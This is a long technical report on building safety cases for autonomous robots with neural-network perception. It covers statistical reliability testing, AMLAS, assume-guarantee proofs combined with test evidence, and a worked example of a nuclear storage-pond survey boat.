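In the Siemens problem, weighting inputs by how often they occur in use raises the estimated error rate because more of those inputs fall near the boundary between the two classes, where the network makes most of its errors.

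All three estimates are below the ordinary test error, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the networks' robustness. Their method also lowers the estimates by taking the network's own majority answer as correct when a cell contains no labelled example, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score there. This is a strong assumption, as they acknowledge, if there are regions where the network performs very badly, and those regions matter most in a safety case.

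The upper limit on λ that they give for the Siemens problem, 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence, needs checking. It follows from their formula only if the figures they list as variances are really standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the limit should be about 0.0088.

The space of real images contains far too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a sample of cells. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the network on deliberately altered images, called adversarial training, improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On the wheeled robot, it made the network more robust but cut its average precision from 0.98 to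 about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that gaining robustness at the expense of precision can reduce overall reliability.

The method covers only whether the network labels an object correctly, not whether it locates the object correctly, detects it early enough or keeps track of it. The drum-store argument depends on the system forming a belief about the obstacle *in time*, so correct labels would support only part of that premise.

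### Organising the evidence

An error rate needs a supporting argument that explains why the data are suitable, why the rate is low enough and who checked. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process developed at the University of York for building such an argument. The six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and lists 34 items of evidence.

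In the drum store, the engineers would start with the collision hazard and derive a requirement, such as detecting any pallet within three metres with a stated probability of failure on demand. At the data stage, they would have to show that the images include dim aisles and covered pallets. At the verification stage, a separate team would test the network on images its developers had never seen. AMLAS does not produce a failure probability, so the engineers would still have to estimate it from statistical tests.

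Engineers have since used AMLAS more widely. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) discusses applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and reward. However, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully covering systems that continue to learn in use, so the process suits networks that stay fixed once in service.

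### How test evidence expires

Test results can stop applying to a network when the building changes, even if the network stays the same. New lamps or shinier drums could produce pictures unlike any in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues propose a runtime monitor, a program that compares each new input with groups of past cases and rejects the network's answer if the input resembles known mistakes. The drum-store robot could stop whenever its monitor does not recognise the scene. A monitor that rejected everything would be safe, but the robot could never do its job, so the engineers have to choose how much to let through, then measure how often the monitor is wrong.

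Retraining creates a new network, so the count of failure-free demands goes back to zero when developers retrain after a failure. They cannusually correct one mistake in isolation, because training adjusts weights that the network also uses for other images. The retrained network may recognise the pallet it used to miss but fail on one it used to recognise. Conservative Bayesian methods can carry over some confidence if there is good evidence that the new version is an improvement. Repeating the old tests does not provide enough evidence, because if the developers retrain until the network passes the same 46,000 demands, those demands are no longer a fair sample.

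An attacker also invalidates the calculation, because a probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over situations that arise in normal use, and an attacker picks the situations in which the network fails. Someone who discovers a sticker that hides a pallet from the network can put it on every pallet, so that the network fails every time. The measured pfd remains correct for pallets without stickers.

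Formal verification gives only limited help against this. Bensalem and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods for proving robustness worked on networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks had millions. Such proofs also cover only small changes to an image, and a sticker can make a large one. The safety case needs separate evidence about security, such as control over who can enter the store.

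### Language models

A robot might also use a language model to interpret instructions such as "check the drums by the door again". The tester then has to sample from everything an operator might type or say. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Testers therefore need to know which tasks operators will request and how they will phrase their requests.

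*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the operational profile to language models by dividing tasks into categories and weighting each by its expected use. The result can depend mostly on these weights. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, GPT-4o would answer about 87% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 59% correctly.

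Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. They say it does not apply to agents that carry memory from one task to the next, as a robot on a long inspection probably would. Zhao suggests treating a whole conversation as one demand and gives a hypothetical target for a customer-support system of 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. By the rule for failure-free tests, meeting that target takes 119 independent conversations. Showing a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence would take 30,000, each with a reliable judgement of the outcome. Zhao's wider proposal, which combines the profile, variations in wording, imperfect judges and dependence between turns, is a research plan that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

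Test results for one version of a model may also not hold for another. A supplier can change a model that customers use over the internet, and Zhao cites substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart. Tunctürk and colleagues used two such models without fixing a dated version, so anyone repeating their tests could be testing different software. Even if the model stays the same, changing its standing instructions or the documents it can search may alter its behaviour.

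Researchers have begun to write safety cases for vehicles that use these models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers argument templates for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into driving actions. Developers would still have to fill in the templates with test results for their own vehicle. In the drum store, the developers could make such tests more meaningful by running a fixed copy of the model on the robot's own computer and clearing its memory before each instruction, but an operator could still phrase a request in a way that no tester had tried.

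## How are a proof and test results joined in one argument?

The proof shows that the symbolic core acts safely *if* its interface predicates are true, and the tests show how often they are true. The combined argument is valid only if the testers measured what the proof assumes, which takes several more claims to establish.

### The conditional

Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply it to a car that uses a neural network. They split the system into two parts, M₁ and M₂. If M₁ has the safety property P whenever an assumption A holds, and M₂ makes A hold, then the whole system has P:

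M₁ ⊨ (A → P) and M₂ ⊨ A, therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P.

Here ⊨ means "satisfies" and ∥ means "running together with".

In their example, the car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. M₁ is the braking system and the vehicle, and M₂ is the network that classifies camera images. M₁ can guarantee only that the car stops when the network labels the light red, so the argument also needs A, the statement that a red light always gets a red label.

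Păsăreanu and colleagues also want to prove A, but only for limited regions of similar inputs. They tried this on a drone collision-avoidance system whose networks take five numbers as input instead of a picture. They proved that the networks could not give any wrong answer in 125 regions and could not give particular wrong answers in another 52, but there is no guarantee outside those regions.

Tests can replace the proof about M₂, but the conclusion is then weaker. "A always holds" becomes "A fails on at most one demand in 10,000", so the system may also fail that often, in addition to any failures of the wiring or brakes. The proof about M₁ is still useful because it rules out bad decisions by the core, so the testers can focus on whether the predicates are true.

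John Rushby, on a page at SRI International, suggests designing autonomous systems so that learned components build a model of the surroundings and conventional software acts on it. Testers could generate scenes from a simulated world, then compare the system's model with that world. If they only ran the whole system and looked for hazardous outcomes, they would mix up errors in the model with errors in the actions. Rushby calls these ideas highly speculative.

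### The claims for one predicate

Suppose people sometimes enter the drum store while the robot is working. The developers paint a line around the work area, train the network to report "person in the work area", and give the agent a new top rule, which is to stop whenever it believes this predicate. A demand is now one visit by a person to the work area. To conclude that the robot will rarely hit anyone, the safety case needs all of these claims:

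| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Whenever the agent believes "person in the work area", it issues "stop" | Model checking |
| Miss rate | The network fails to report a person in time on at most 1 visit in 10,000 | Statistical tests |
| Meaning | Anyone the robot could hit counts as "in the work area" in the tests | A shared definition, tried on borderline scenes |
| Persistence | Errors do not last, or add up, long enough to cause a collision more often than the miss rate allows | Tests of whole visits, analysis of the agent's rules |
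| Conditions | The proof and the tests both apply to the store as it is now | Comparison of the two lists of assumptions |
| Delivery | The predicate reaches the agent unaltered, and the robot halts in time | Tests of the interface code and brakes |
| Completeness | The robot has no other way to hit a person | Hazard analysis |

The verification team will naturally produce the evidence about the core, and the test team will produce the evidence about the miss rate. The claims about meaning, persistence and conditions concern both teams' work, so each team may assume the other has dealt with them.

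### Whether the predicate means the same thing

The model checker processes "person in the work area" only as a symbol, and its result would be the same if the developers had named the symbol "q17". The test team gives the symbol a meaning by deciding which pictures count as showing a person in the work area. If the labellers mark a person only when at least half the body is visible, they won't mark a worker kneeling behind a drum with one leg in the aisle. The network could then get a perfect test score, and the robot could still run over the worker's leg.

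Meanings can also change in translation. In an example safety case on the Autonomy and Verification website, engineers manually translated collision-avoidance requirements from structured English twice, once into Gwendolen and once into the verification model for AJPF. The labelling instructions for a neural network would be a third translation, probably by different people.

The link between the network's measured performance and the needs of the whole system is the part of the argument most often left out. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier safety-case templates for automated driving dealt with the vehicle or the network but gave few details of how the two connect. One template included sample claims of at most 89 crashes per million miles and of a network that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them, but it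 had no argument about how the second figure affects the first. The paper discusses only a handful of published templates, so it cannot show how common the omission is in industry.

A reviewer should ask for the written definition of the predicate, the labelling instructions, and a set of borderline scenes that the hazard analysts and the labellers have judged separately. If the analysts count a person whom the labellers don't, the argument has a gap. The labellers' definition can be broader than the analysts', though. If the labellers also count people standing a metre outside the line, the robot may stop more often than necessary, but the safety argument still holds.

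### Errors that last or add up

Suppose a person works three metres in front of the robot for ten minutes, and the agent completes one reasoning cycle a second. The network misses the person in 1% of cycles. When it does, the agent loses its belief that anyone is there and drives forward one metre. The obstacle predicate doesn't prevent this if the same network also misses the person as an obstacle. Three misses, consecutive or not, are enough for a collision. Over 600 cycles, the chance of at least three is about 94% if misses are independent, so the robot will probably hit the person even though the network is right in 99% of cycles and the agent always obeys its rule.

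The developers could make the agent keep its belief until the network has reported a clear area ten times in a row. It would then take ten consecutive misses to cause harm. If misses are independent, the chance that a particular ten cycles are all misses is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But consecutive pictures look alike, so one miss makes another likely. If 90% of misses are followed by another miss, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260. The error rate per picture is 1% in both cases, so that rate alone cannot support a claim about visits.

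The agent can also prolong an error. If the interface sends only changes, such as "person entered" and "person left", one false "person left" leaves the agent with a wrong belief until the next message.

Salay and colleagues use "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a situation in which a wrong action would cause a crash with the sequences of errors that would trigger that action. For example, a car waiting to turn left may fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames and pull out. They set limits on how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows. Their argument also needs a claim that the patterns cover all the hazardous errors.

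Suppose a person enters the drum store once every ten hours, a dangerous run of errors occurs on 1 visit in 10,000, and half of those runs end in a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Which runs are dangerous depends on the agent's rules, such as whether it waits for ten clear reports, so the testers cannot identify them until the developers have settled those rules.

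### Whether both results apply in the same conditions

The proof and the tests depend on different conditions, and the conclusion holds only when both sets of conditions are met. For example, the proof may assume that beliefs change only when the agent acts, and the tests may cover only certain lighting, clothing and robot speeds. If the robot later drives twice as fast, the proof about its decisions still holds, but the network has less time to detect a person and the brakes need more distance.

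The proof can remain valid when the network changes, but the test results depend partly on the core, because the agent's rules affect what the camera records. If the developers change the rules so that the robot approaches drums from the other side, people will appear against different backgrounds, and the measured miss rate may no longer apply. A reviewer should therefore ask for new evidence about the network after the rules change, even if nobody has retrained it.

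### Side claims

In CAE, a side claim justifies a step in the argument by explaining why the sub-claims are enough to support the conclusion. In the drum store, the claims about meaning, persistence, conditions and completeness are all side claims.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) is a proposal for making assurance cases more rigorous, and side claims are central to it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. In one of their examples, a test process is sound if the method of judging results and the procedure are both sound and the tested software is the software in use. This step is deductive only with a side claim that nothing else could make the process unsound, and that claim needs its own evidence.

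Their framework builds arguments from five standard steps called "blocks". The most relevant here is substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes it as converting "something measured" into "something useful". For the drum-store network, substitution might convert the measured claim that it handled 46,000 successive visits without a miss into the useful claim that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴. This step relies on a side claim that the statistical model is valid and the testers applied it correctly.

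Even the claim about test results needs careful wording. Bloomfield and Rushby begin with "passed N tests", but note that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. They therefore change the claim to say that the system handled N successive demands without failure and had no other failures.

Authors often leave out side claims to keep a diagram readable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits them, with a warning that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software tools could insert a side claim reading "something missing here" wherever a step is incomplete, so reviewers can see the gap.

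Rushby also separates the leaves of the argument tree, which hold evidence, from the interior, which holds reasoning. People have to judge whether evidence is good enough to establish a claim, but they can check the interior by logic. A formal proof is itself logic, but it belongs at a leaf because it is evidence about a program or model. Other claims must connect it to the real robot, such as the claim that the robot runs the verified version. The test report is another leaf. A simple step joins the proof and the test report: if every claim in the table is true, the robot will hit people no more often than the stated rate.

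Making that step deductive moves much of the doubt into the completeness claim rather than removing it. That claim is hard to support because nobody can list every way a person could be hit, but a reviewer can at least see it and challenge it. Calculating how much confidence the conclusion deserves is a separate step.

### Using a different technique for each component

Heterogeneous verification means choosing a suitable technique for each component and combining the results. In the drum store, that could mean model checking for the agent, statistical tests for the network and physical trials for the brakes. In *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) draw on nuclear, offshore and space projects and conclude that most requirements need several techniques.

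A proof and test results are hard to combine because they rely on different descriptions of the robot. A model checker may treat "stop" as instantaneous, while a brake trial measures it in centimetres. The proof covers every case in a model, while the tests give a rate with a confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues use contracts as a common language, giving each component a written assumption and guarantee regardless of which tool checks it. Salay and colleagues instead express every claim as a limit on a probability. Both methods still rely on people using each term with the same meaning.

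*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) combines two techniques to analyse a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down above one radiation threshold and halts above a higher one. RoboChart and its model checker verify the robot's logic, while PRISM calculates the probabilities of different mission outcomes. Both models start from the same written scenario, which helps keep them consistent. When a PRISM result changes, a program updates the assurance argument automatically, but engineers have to link the RoboChart results by hand. If they forget, the two halves of the argument could describe different versions of the robot.

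### Is a proof a credible safety argument?

Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, collect mistakes from safety arguments they have seen, mostly for autonomous road vehicles. One concern is the edge case, a rare situation that the designers did not anticipate and that needs special treatment. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), an extract from the paper, they accept that formal methods could help, but ask whether edge cases could undermine the assumptions behind a proof. For example, even a light haze could make the perception system fail. In another extract, *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations*, they accept the value of a safety case for the parts of a vehicle that don't do perception, but insist that a credible case for the whole vehicle must argue that perception is safe rather than assume it.

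Tests may miss the problem too, because people choose them using human categories. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) imagine a network that has learned to use shirt colour to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Testers wouldn't think to vary it. If everyone in the drum store were issued new grey overalls, the network could miss them all on the same day.

A proof can also succeed because its assumptions are too favourable. In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) describe a car controller that never brakes but passes verification because the modelled obstacles always move out of its way. The assumptions can instead exclude every situation in which the controller has to act. The researchers derive conditions that prevent either error from letting a faulty controller pass, and check those conditions with a theorem prover.

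The best reply to Kane and colleagues is that a conditional proof lists its assumptions, so reviewers can challenge them, and testers don't also have to search for bad decisions by the core. Engineers can also write assumptions about the network formally and have a monitor check them while the robot runs. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reopening the matching claim in the assurance case whenever such a monitor detects a violation.

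This reply works for an argument that includes all the claims in the table, but not for one that offers only the proof. It also cannot show that the list of assumptions is complete. Selvaraj and colleagues' conditions catch two modelling errors, but they would not reveal that a network fails to recognise people in grey overalls.

A forum post, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, defends the narrower goal of proving that a car's behaviour does not cause harm, rather than that no harm will occur. That is a reasonable standard for a driver, because another car could swerve into them. It is less useful in the drum store, where the operator has a duty to reduce the risk to workers even if a worker steps in front of the robot by mistake.

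## What does such a case look like for a nuclear storage-pond robot?

Anderson's *RAIN Robot operation SC Strawman* (2022) is an example safety case for a robot boat that surveys a nuclear storage pond on its own. It describes two alternative ways to protect against collisions. Method 1 uses a mechanical guard, so the safety argument depends very little on the boat's AI. Method 2 relies on a formally verified symbolic core and a conventional collision sensor, but not on the neural network that also detects obstacles.

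The boat is hypothetical, and its safety case is a strawman, a draft for others to criticise. ONR and Sellafield both commented on it. Anderson, a researcher at the University of Manchester, says in a set of slides, *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments* (2022), that it was written because few people understood both the technology and how to construct a safety case. The draft has blanks such as "<nnn>" where a real case would have figures, and it cites an unwritten Design Justification Report as evidence for 14 separate arguments. It therefore sets out what evidence a real boat would need, even where the wording suggests that someone has already done the work.

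### The pond and the hazard

The pond holds spent reactor fuel under more than ten metres of water. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) models its boat loosely on Lilypad, a real floating robot. The boat maps the pond with lidar, sonar and a camera, and a neural network classifies the camera's images. A camera hanging from a crane could not map the pond by itself because of sediment. With a good map, the workers who later clear the pond can go straight to the most important places and spend less time beside the water.

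Anderson also lists what could go wrong. The boat could break down and become radioactive waste, its propellers could splash contaminated water up to a metre beyond the pond's edge, or it could hit the fuel or the side of the pond. The worked example is about preventing a collision from damaging the pond's lining and letting out the top 5 cm of water. Anderson assumes that in that case a worker nearby would receive a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts (mSv), and the public none. For comparison, the slides list the dose from a 100-gram bag of Brazil nuts as 0.01 mSv. A real operator would have to replace the 2 mSv with a figure for its own site.

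That low dose depends on precautions outside the boat. Under Anderson's hazard analysis, the boat may run only when the water is at its highest operating level. After a leak, the operator would drain the pond to 5 cm below that level, which still leaves enough water over the fuel. A bund (an outer wall around the pond) can hold everything that leaks, and anyone within ten metres wears protective clothing.

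It may even be possible to show that a collision is harmless. Anderson suggests calculating whether the boat could ever hit the wall hard enough to damage it. A 20 kg boat moving at half a metre per second has 2.5 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 25 cm. If the lining can withstand that, the boat needs no safety function to prevent wall collisions, and nobody has to prove or test how it avoids them. The safety case for Vega, a remote-controlled robot that surveyed a ventilation channel at the Dounreay nuclear site, treated collision as a hazard that needed no mitigation.

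The strawman assumes that the collision hazard does need mitigation. The top claim in its CAE tree is that the boat is adequately safe to map the pond without an operator. Four sub-claims support it: the engineers have identified every hazard and have a strategy for each, they have captured the safety requirements correctly, the boat meets those requirements, and the site operates it under a proper safety management system. The collision claim is several layers further down, where the tree divides into Method 1 and Method 2. A real case would probably keep only one.

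### Method 1: whiskers that cut the power

Flexible "cat's whiskers" surround the boat. When one touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. This guard contains no programmable parts, and it also stops the propellers if it or the control system loses power.

A boat keeps drifting after its propellers stop, so the whiskers protect the wall only if the boat is already moving slowly. The guard therefore depends on a speed limiter. A magnet on the propeller shaft passes a sensor, a simple circuit counts the pulses, and the power goes off if they come too fast. Anderson asks for an analysis showing that the worst possible impact is below the harmful level by some margin. The other evidence includes a study of how each component can fail, independent verification, and a functional test that covers everything the guard does.

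The guard's target pfd is 10⁻⁴. To reach it, Anderson uses switches and relays of the highest integrity level in a one-out-of-four arrangement, where any one of four channels can cut the power. Anderson still thinks the target is hard to reach and suggests adding a short-range analogue sonar that cuts the power when an obstacle is in the boat's path.

In normal operation, the AI steers the boat clear of obstacles, so the whiskers touch nothing. The only claim about the AI is that it will place no more than two demands a year on the guard. Anderson and Dennis explain that frequent demands would wear out the guard and encourage the operator to ignore or disable it. Each demand is also another chance for the guard to fail.

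Testing could plausibly support this small amount of credit. If the boat works for 200 hours a year, two failures a year is one every 100 hours. About 300 hours of realistic operation without such a failure would support the claim at 95% confidence, by the rule for failure-free tests. The claim is about the combined behaviour of the network and the symbolic core, so the same tests can cover both, and Method 1 needs no formal proof.

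The whiskers can only stop the boat, not steer it round an obstacle, and after each stop someone has to get it moving again or fetch it from a contaminated pond.

### Method 2: verified rules and a second sensor

Method 2 lets the boat steer away instead. The safety claim now includes the control system itself, which works as follows:

1. The image classifier and a separate collision sensor each report whether there is an obstacle in the boat's path. The collision sensor could be ultrasonic or lidar, and it runs conventional software.
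2. A one-out-of-two (1oo2) vote combines the reports, so either one is enough to trigger avoidance.
3. The decision maker, a set of rules written in the agent language Gwendolen, chooses what to do. This is the symbolic core.
4. A conventional controller turns the choice into motor commands. To turn away, for example, it keeps one propeller running and reverses the other.

Runtime monitors and a watchdog timer supervise this chain. Runtime monitors are programs that check whether the boat stays within set limits. One might detect that the boat is moving too fast for its distance from an obstacle, another that a temperature reading is impossible for the location. A watchdog timer is a hardware clock that a program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the clock runs out and a relay cuts power to the motors. Anderson rules out resetting the clock from a timer interrupt, a routine that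 the processor runs at fixed intervals, presumably because interrupts can continue after the main program has frozen.

Each part needs different evidence. The requirements for the collision sensor, the decision maker and the monitors and watchdogs are the most detailed:

| Part | Credit | Evidence the case asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | None | None for its accuracy as a safety device |
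| Collision sensor | Yes | Tests that exercise every statement and decision in its software, and a fault-tree analysis showing that it is diverse from the classifier |
| Decision maker | Yes | Model checking, a restricted "safe" subset of the language, code reviews, a qualified Java runtime, tests on the boat's own hardware |
| Conventional controller | Yes | Development to IEC 61508, with both production excellence and independent confidence building |
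| Runtime monitors | Yes | Conventional verification, on separate hardware of a different type |
| Watchdog timers | Yes | A hardware design, with separate timers for the sensor, decision maker, controller and monitors |

The safety function as a whole also needs an impact analysis like the one for the whiskers, an estimate of its failure rate, and repeated tests during its working life. The robot avoids a collision only if the sensor detects the obstacle, the decision maker chooses correctly, and the controller and motors carry out the choice. The classifier is the only part of this chain with a substitute.

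### An uncredited classifier

Anderson leaves out the classifier because of an "inability to justify" its safety, and Anderson and Dennis likewise consider it currently infeasible to make a claim about such a system. In the strawman's wording, the classifier is an "unclaimed support". It may detect an obstacle before the collision sensor does, but the argument is meant to hold even if the classifier never detects one.

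The proof about the decision maker helps make this possible. A model checker can try every combination of classifier and sensor reports, and so prove that the boat takes avoiding action whenever the sensor reports an obstacle, whatever the classifier reports. That proof needs no test data about the classifier. In the drum store, by contrast, the network was the agent's only source of beliefs about the aisle, so the safety argument had to rely on it.

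The evidence needed for the vote depends on where it takes place. Anderson and Dennis describe it as a step before the decision maker, but in the strawman's list of assumptions it is part of the decision maker's logic. Model checking can cover the vote if it is part of that logic, but a separate voting device needs its own evidence, because a faulty one could discard a correct warning from the sensor.

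Even if the assurance case takes no credit for the classifier, its false alarms can still disrupt the boat. Anderson states that the collision sensor, together with a timer, can override any input from the classifier. In a 1oo2 vote, this can be true only when the classifier misses something. If the sensor could also cancel the classifier's alarms, the classifier would have no influence. A classifier that reports obstacles everywhere could therefore keep the boat turning or stop it altogether.

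Most false alarms would only spoil the survey. But a boat that swerves to avoid an imaginary obstacle could turn towards a real wall, and would then rely on the collision sensor to detect it in time. Operators might also disconnect a classifier that raises too many false alarms. A real case would therefore need a limit on false alarms, and testers could show that the classifier meets it with a modest number of trials.

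The classifier also affects how often the boat needs protecting. The strawman's risk estimate assumes at most two dangerous failures a year from each of two hazards, collision and splashing, before any safety function acts. Anderson attributes this rate mainly to the classifier. If the classifier were ten times worse, the collision sensor would have to prevent far more collisions, and more would happen despite it. The case gives the classifier no credit for detecting an obstacle when the safety function has to act, but still relies on it to limit how often that happens.

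### What the decision maker relies on

The boat has no second, different decision maker, and Anderson relies on formal verification to justify the credit for this part. The runtime monitors provide some backup because they can put the boat into a safe state after a bad decision. However, they use data from the sensors, so they may also miss an obstacle that the sensors cannot detect. One of Anderson's examples for the environmental monitor is an obstacle that absorbs sonar. The operator would do better to look for such objects before launching the boat than to rely on a monitor to detect a missing echo.

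Anderson claims that verification gives a mathematical proof "end-to-end", from the requirements to the code on the boat's processor. The process doesn't support so strong a claim, because it begins with the two hand translations from English described earlier. Someone who misunderstands a requirement could make the same mistake in both translations, and the check would still pass. Reviews can catch such mistakes but can't prove that none remain.

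The other end of the chain also has a gap. Anderson proposes running the model checker on the boat's own processor, which would be better than checking the agent only on a desktop computer, but the runtime, hardware and timing would still need separate evidence, as with any AJPF result. Anderson and Dennis know of no program model checker that can handle timing constraints, so they propose a timer that triggers a safe default, such as a complete stop, if the boat has not avoided the obstacle in time. Elsewhere, Anderson says a similar timer may need to be added for doses above 2 mSv. The proof does not cover timing at any dose, so the timer looks necessary in every version of Method 2.

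The Java runtime is another assumption written as fact. According to the strawman, a real-time Java virtual machine "has been qualified to SIL 3" on a particular safety-certified operating system, but the hardware name is blank. A bracketed note mentions work at the University of York and suggests that someone could perhaps develop such a machine. An ordinary Java system can pause unpredictably to free memory, which is a serious problem for a program that has to react to a wall in time.

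Method 2 also limits how much the decision maker can do. Anderson estimates that verification could take more than 24 hours once the agent has over 100,000 states, and gives a rule of thumb based on *n*, the number of incoming predicates plus the number of possible actions. The rule is worded as "to the power of 2", but its worked limit of *n* = 16 makes sense only if the number of states is 2ⁿ, which gives 65,536 states for *n* = 16 and 131,072 for *n* = 17. Engineers can exceed this limit by restricting the combinations of inputs that the checker has to try. Otherwise the decision maker has to stay small, and the unverifiable classifier still has to make the difficult judgements about what is in the water.

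The collision sensor, the decision maker and the motors share a power source, so one electrical fault could affect parts that ought to fail separately. The sensor and the decision maker also share power-smoothing circuits, while the motors have their own. A complete power cut is safe because the propellers stop. A brief voltage dip is more worrying because it could disrupt the sensor and the decision maker together while the motors keep running. Method 1's guard also shares a power supply with the control system but is otherwise independent of it. The weakness is milder there because the guard has no software for a dip to corrupt.

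The reliability claimed for the equipment also doesn't match its importance. Anderson puts the safety function in the lowest of the three nuclear safety classes because the assumed dose is low. The depth limiter in ONR's silo example was in the same class and had a pfd between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Yet the strawman claims failure figures of 10⁻⁴ for the sensor and for the decision maker with its monitors. An assessor could reasonably ask why development to the lowest class justifies a claim at least a hundred times stronger.

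### What an operator could use now

Anderson and Dennis are "reasonably certain" that an operator could use Method 1 now. They think Method 2 is feasible in the medium term, once the right programming languages and verification tools are available. The existing tools for verifying Gwendolen agents are academic software that depends on Java, and Anderson and Dennis would prefer a language and an operating system designed for safety-critical work. They consider the method sound and the tools the main obstacle, but this seems too favorable to the "end-to-end" claim, since a better language would not remove the hand translations.

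Even with better tools, Method 2 might not be enough by itself. The operator must reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and whiskers are cheap. Anderson accepts that ONR might consider it reasonably practicable to add them to Method 2 even for a dose below 2 mSv. The boat would then steer round most obstacles and stop if it touched one, and the safety argument could rely mainly on the whiskers. Anderson and Dennis would need to combine the two methods into a single argument that covers faults that could disable both, such as the failure of a shared power supply.

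Dennis has since helped to build part of Method 2 on a real robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a Gwendolen agent to a four-wheeled inspection robot. The agent's only job is to stop the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. Conventional navigation software drives the robot the rest of the time, though the design would also allow neural networks to do so. The researchers checked the agent with AJPF, then used Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to verify its connection to the rest of the robot. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in this kind of connecting code. Benjumea and colleagues tested the complete system in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory.

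This agent is closer to a guard than to Method 2's decision maker, because it stops the robot without choosing a way round, but it is far more complex than a whisker and a relay. It runs alongside Java code and receives its data through messaging software that the researchers did not verify. In the simulated version, the agent and the navigation software also read the same laser scans, so a faulty scanner could give both of them wrong data. Timing also remains critical, because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

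## How have other nuclear and space projects divided the evidence?

Anderson's boat avoids the problem of its neural classifier by not relying on it. Most other nuclear and space projects have not faced this problem. Of the five below, four proved properties of robots that had no neural component, so their success is weak evidence that a proof and test results can together support one conclusion. The fifth, a robotic glovebox, would rely on a neural network, but its developers had not yet proved or tested anything.

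| Project | Proved | Tested | Monitored | Learned part | One argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Curiosity rover | Decisions, sensor interface, messages to the hardware | Whole rover, in simulation | Wind and radiation readings | None | No |
| Indoor inspection rover | Battery use, route planning, coverage of small grids | Nothing reported | Nothing yet | None described | Yes, unfinished |
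| Debris-grasping arm | Choice of grip, in a model | Whole system, in simulation and a laboratory | Eight requirements, from log files | None | No |
| Nuclear patrol robot | Control logic, in a model | Nothing reported | Nothing yet | None | Yes, partly automated |
| Nuclear glovebox | Nothing | Nothing reported | Nothing yet | Camera vision | Yes, about 40% complete |

### What the projects proved

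People on Earth make most of the real Curiosity rover's decisions, and a message to Mars takes between 4 and 24 minutes. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated copy of the rover a Gwendolen agent so that it could decide for itself. The rover patrols a few waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and must not open its arm or mast in strong wind. No single tool could check all of its software, so the researchers used four techniques:

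| Technique | What it checked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | The agent's program | If the agent sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there |
| Dafny | A model of how the agent responds to its surroundings | The agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| FDR4 | A model of the messages between the agent and the hardware | Every command to the arm eventually gets a result |
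| Runtime monitors | Messages in the running simulation | If wind and radiation are both below 5, the rover classes conditions as "fine" |

Cardoso and colleagues left linking these results to future work. The AJPF property can hold only if the agent eventually receives a report that the rover has arrived. The FDR4 check supports this only partially, because it shows that a command always gets a result, but that result could be a report that the wheels are stuck. The Dafny proof is about a separate model of the agent's decisions, so someone would also have to show that this model matches the Gwendolen program.

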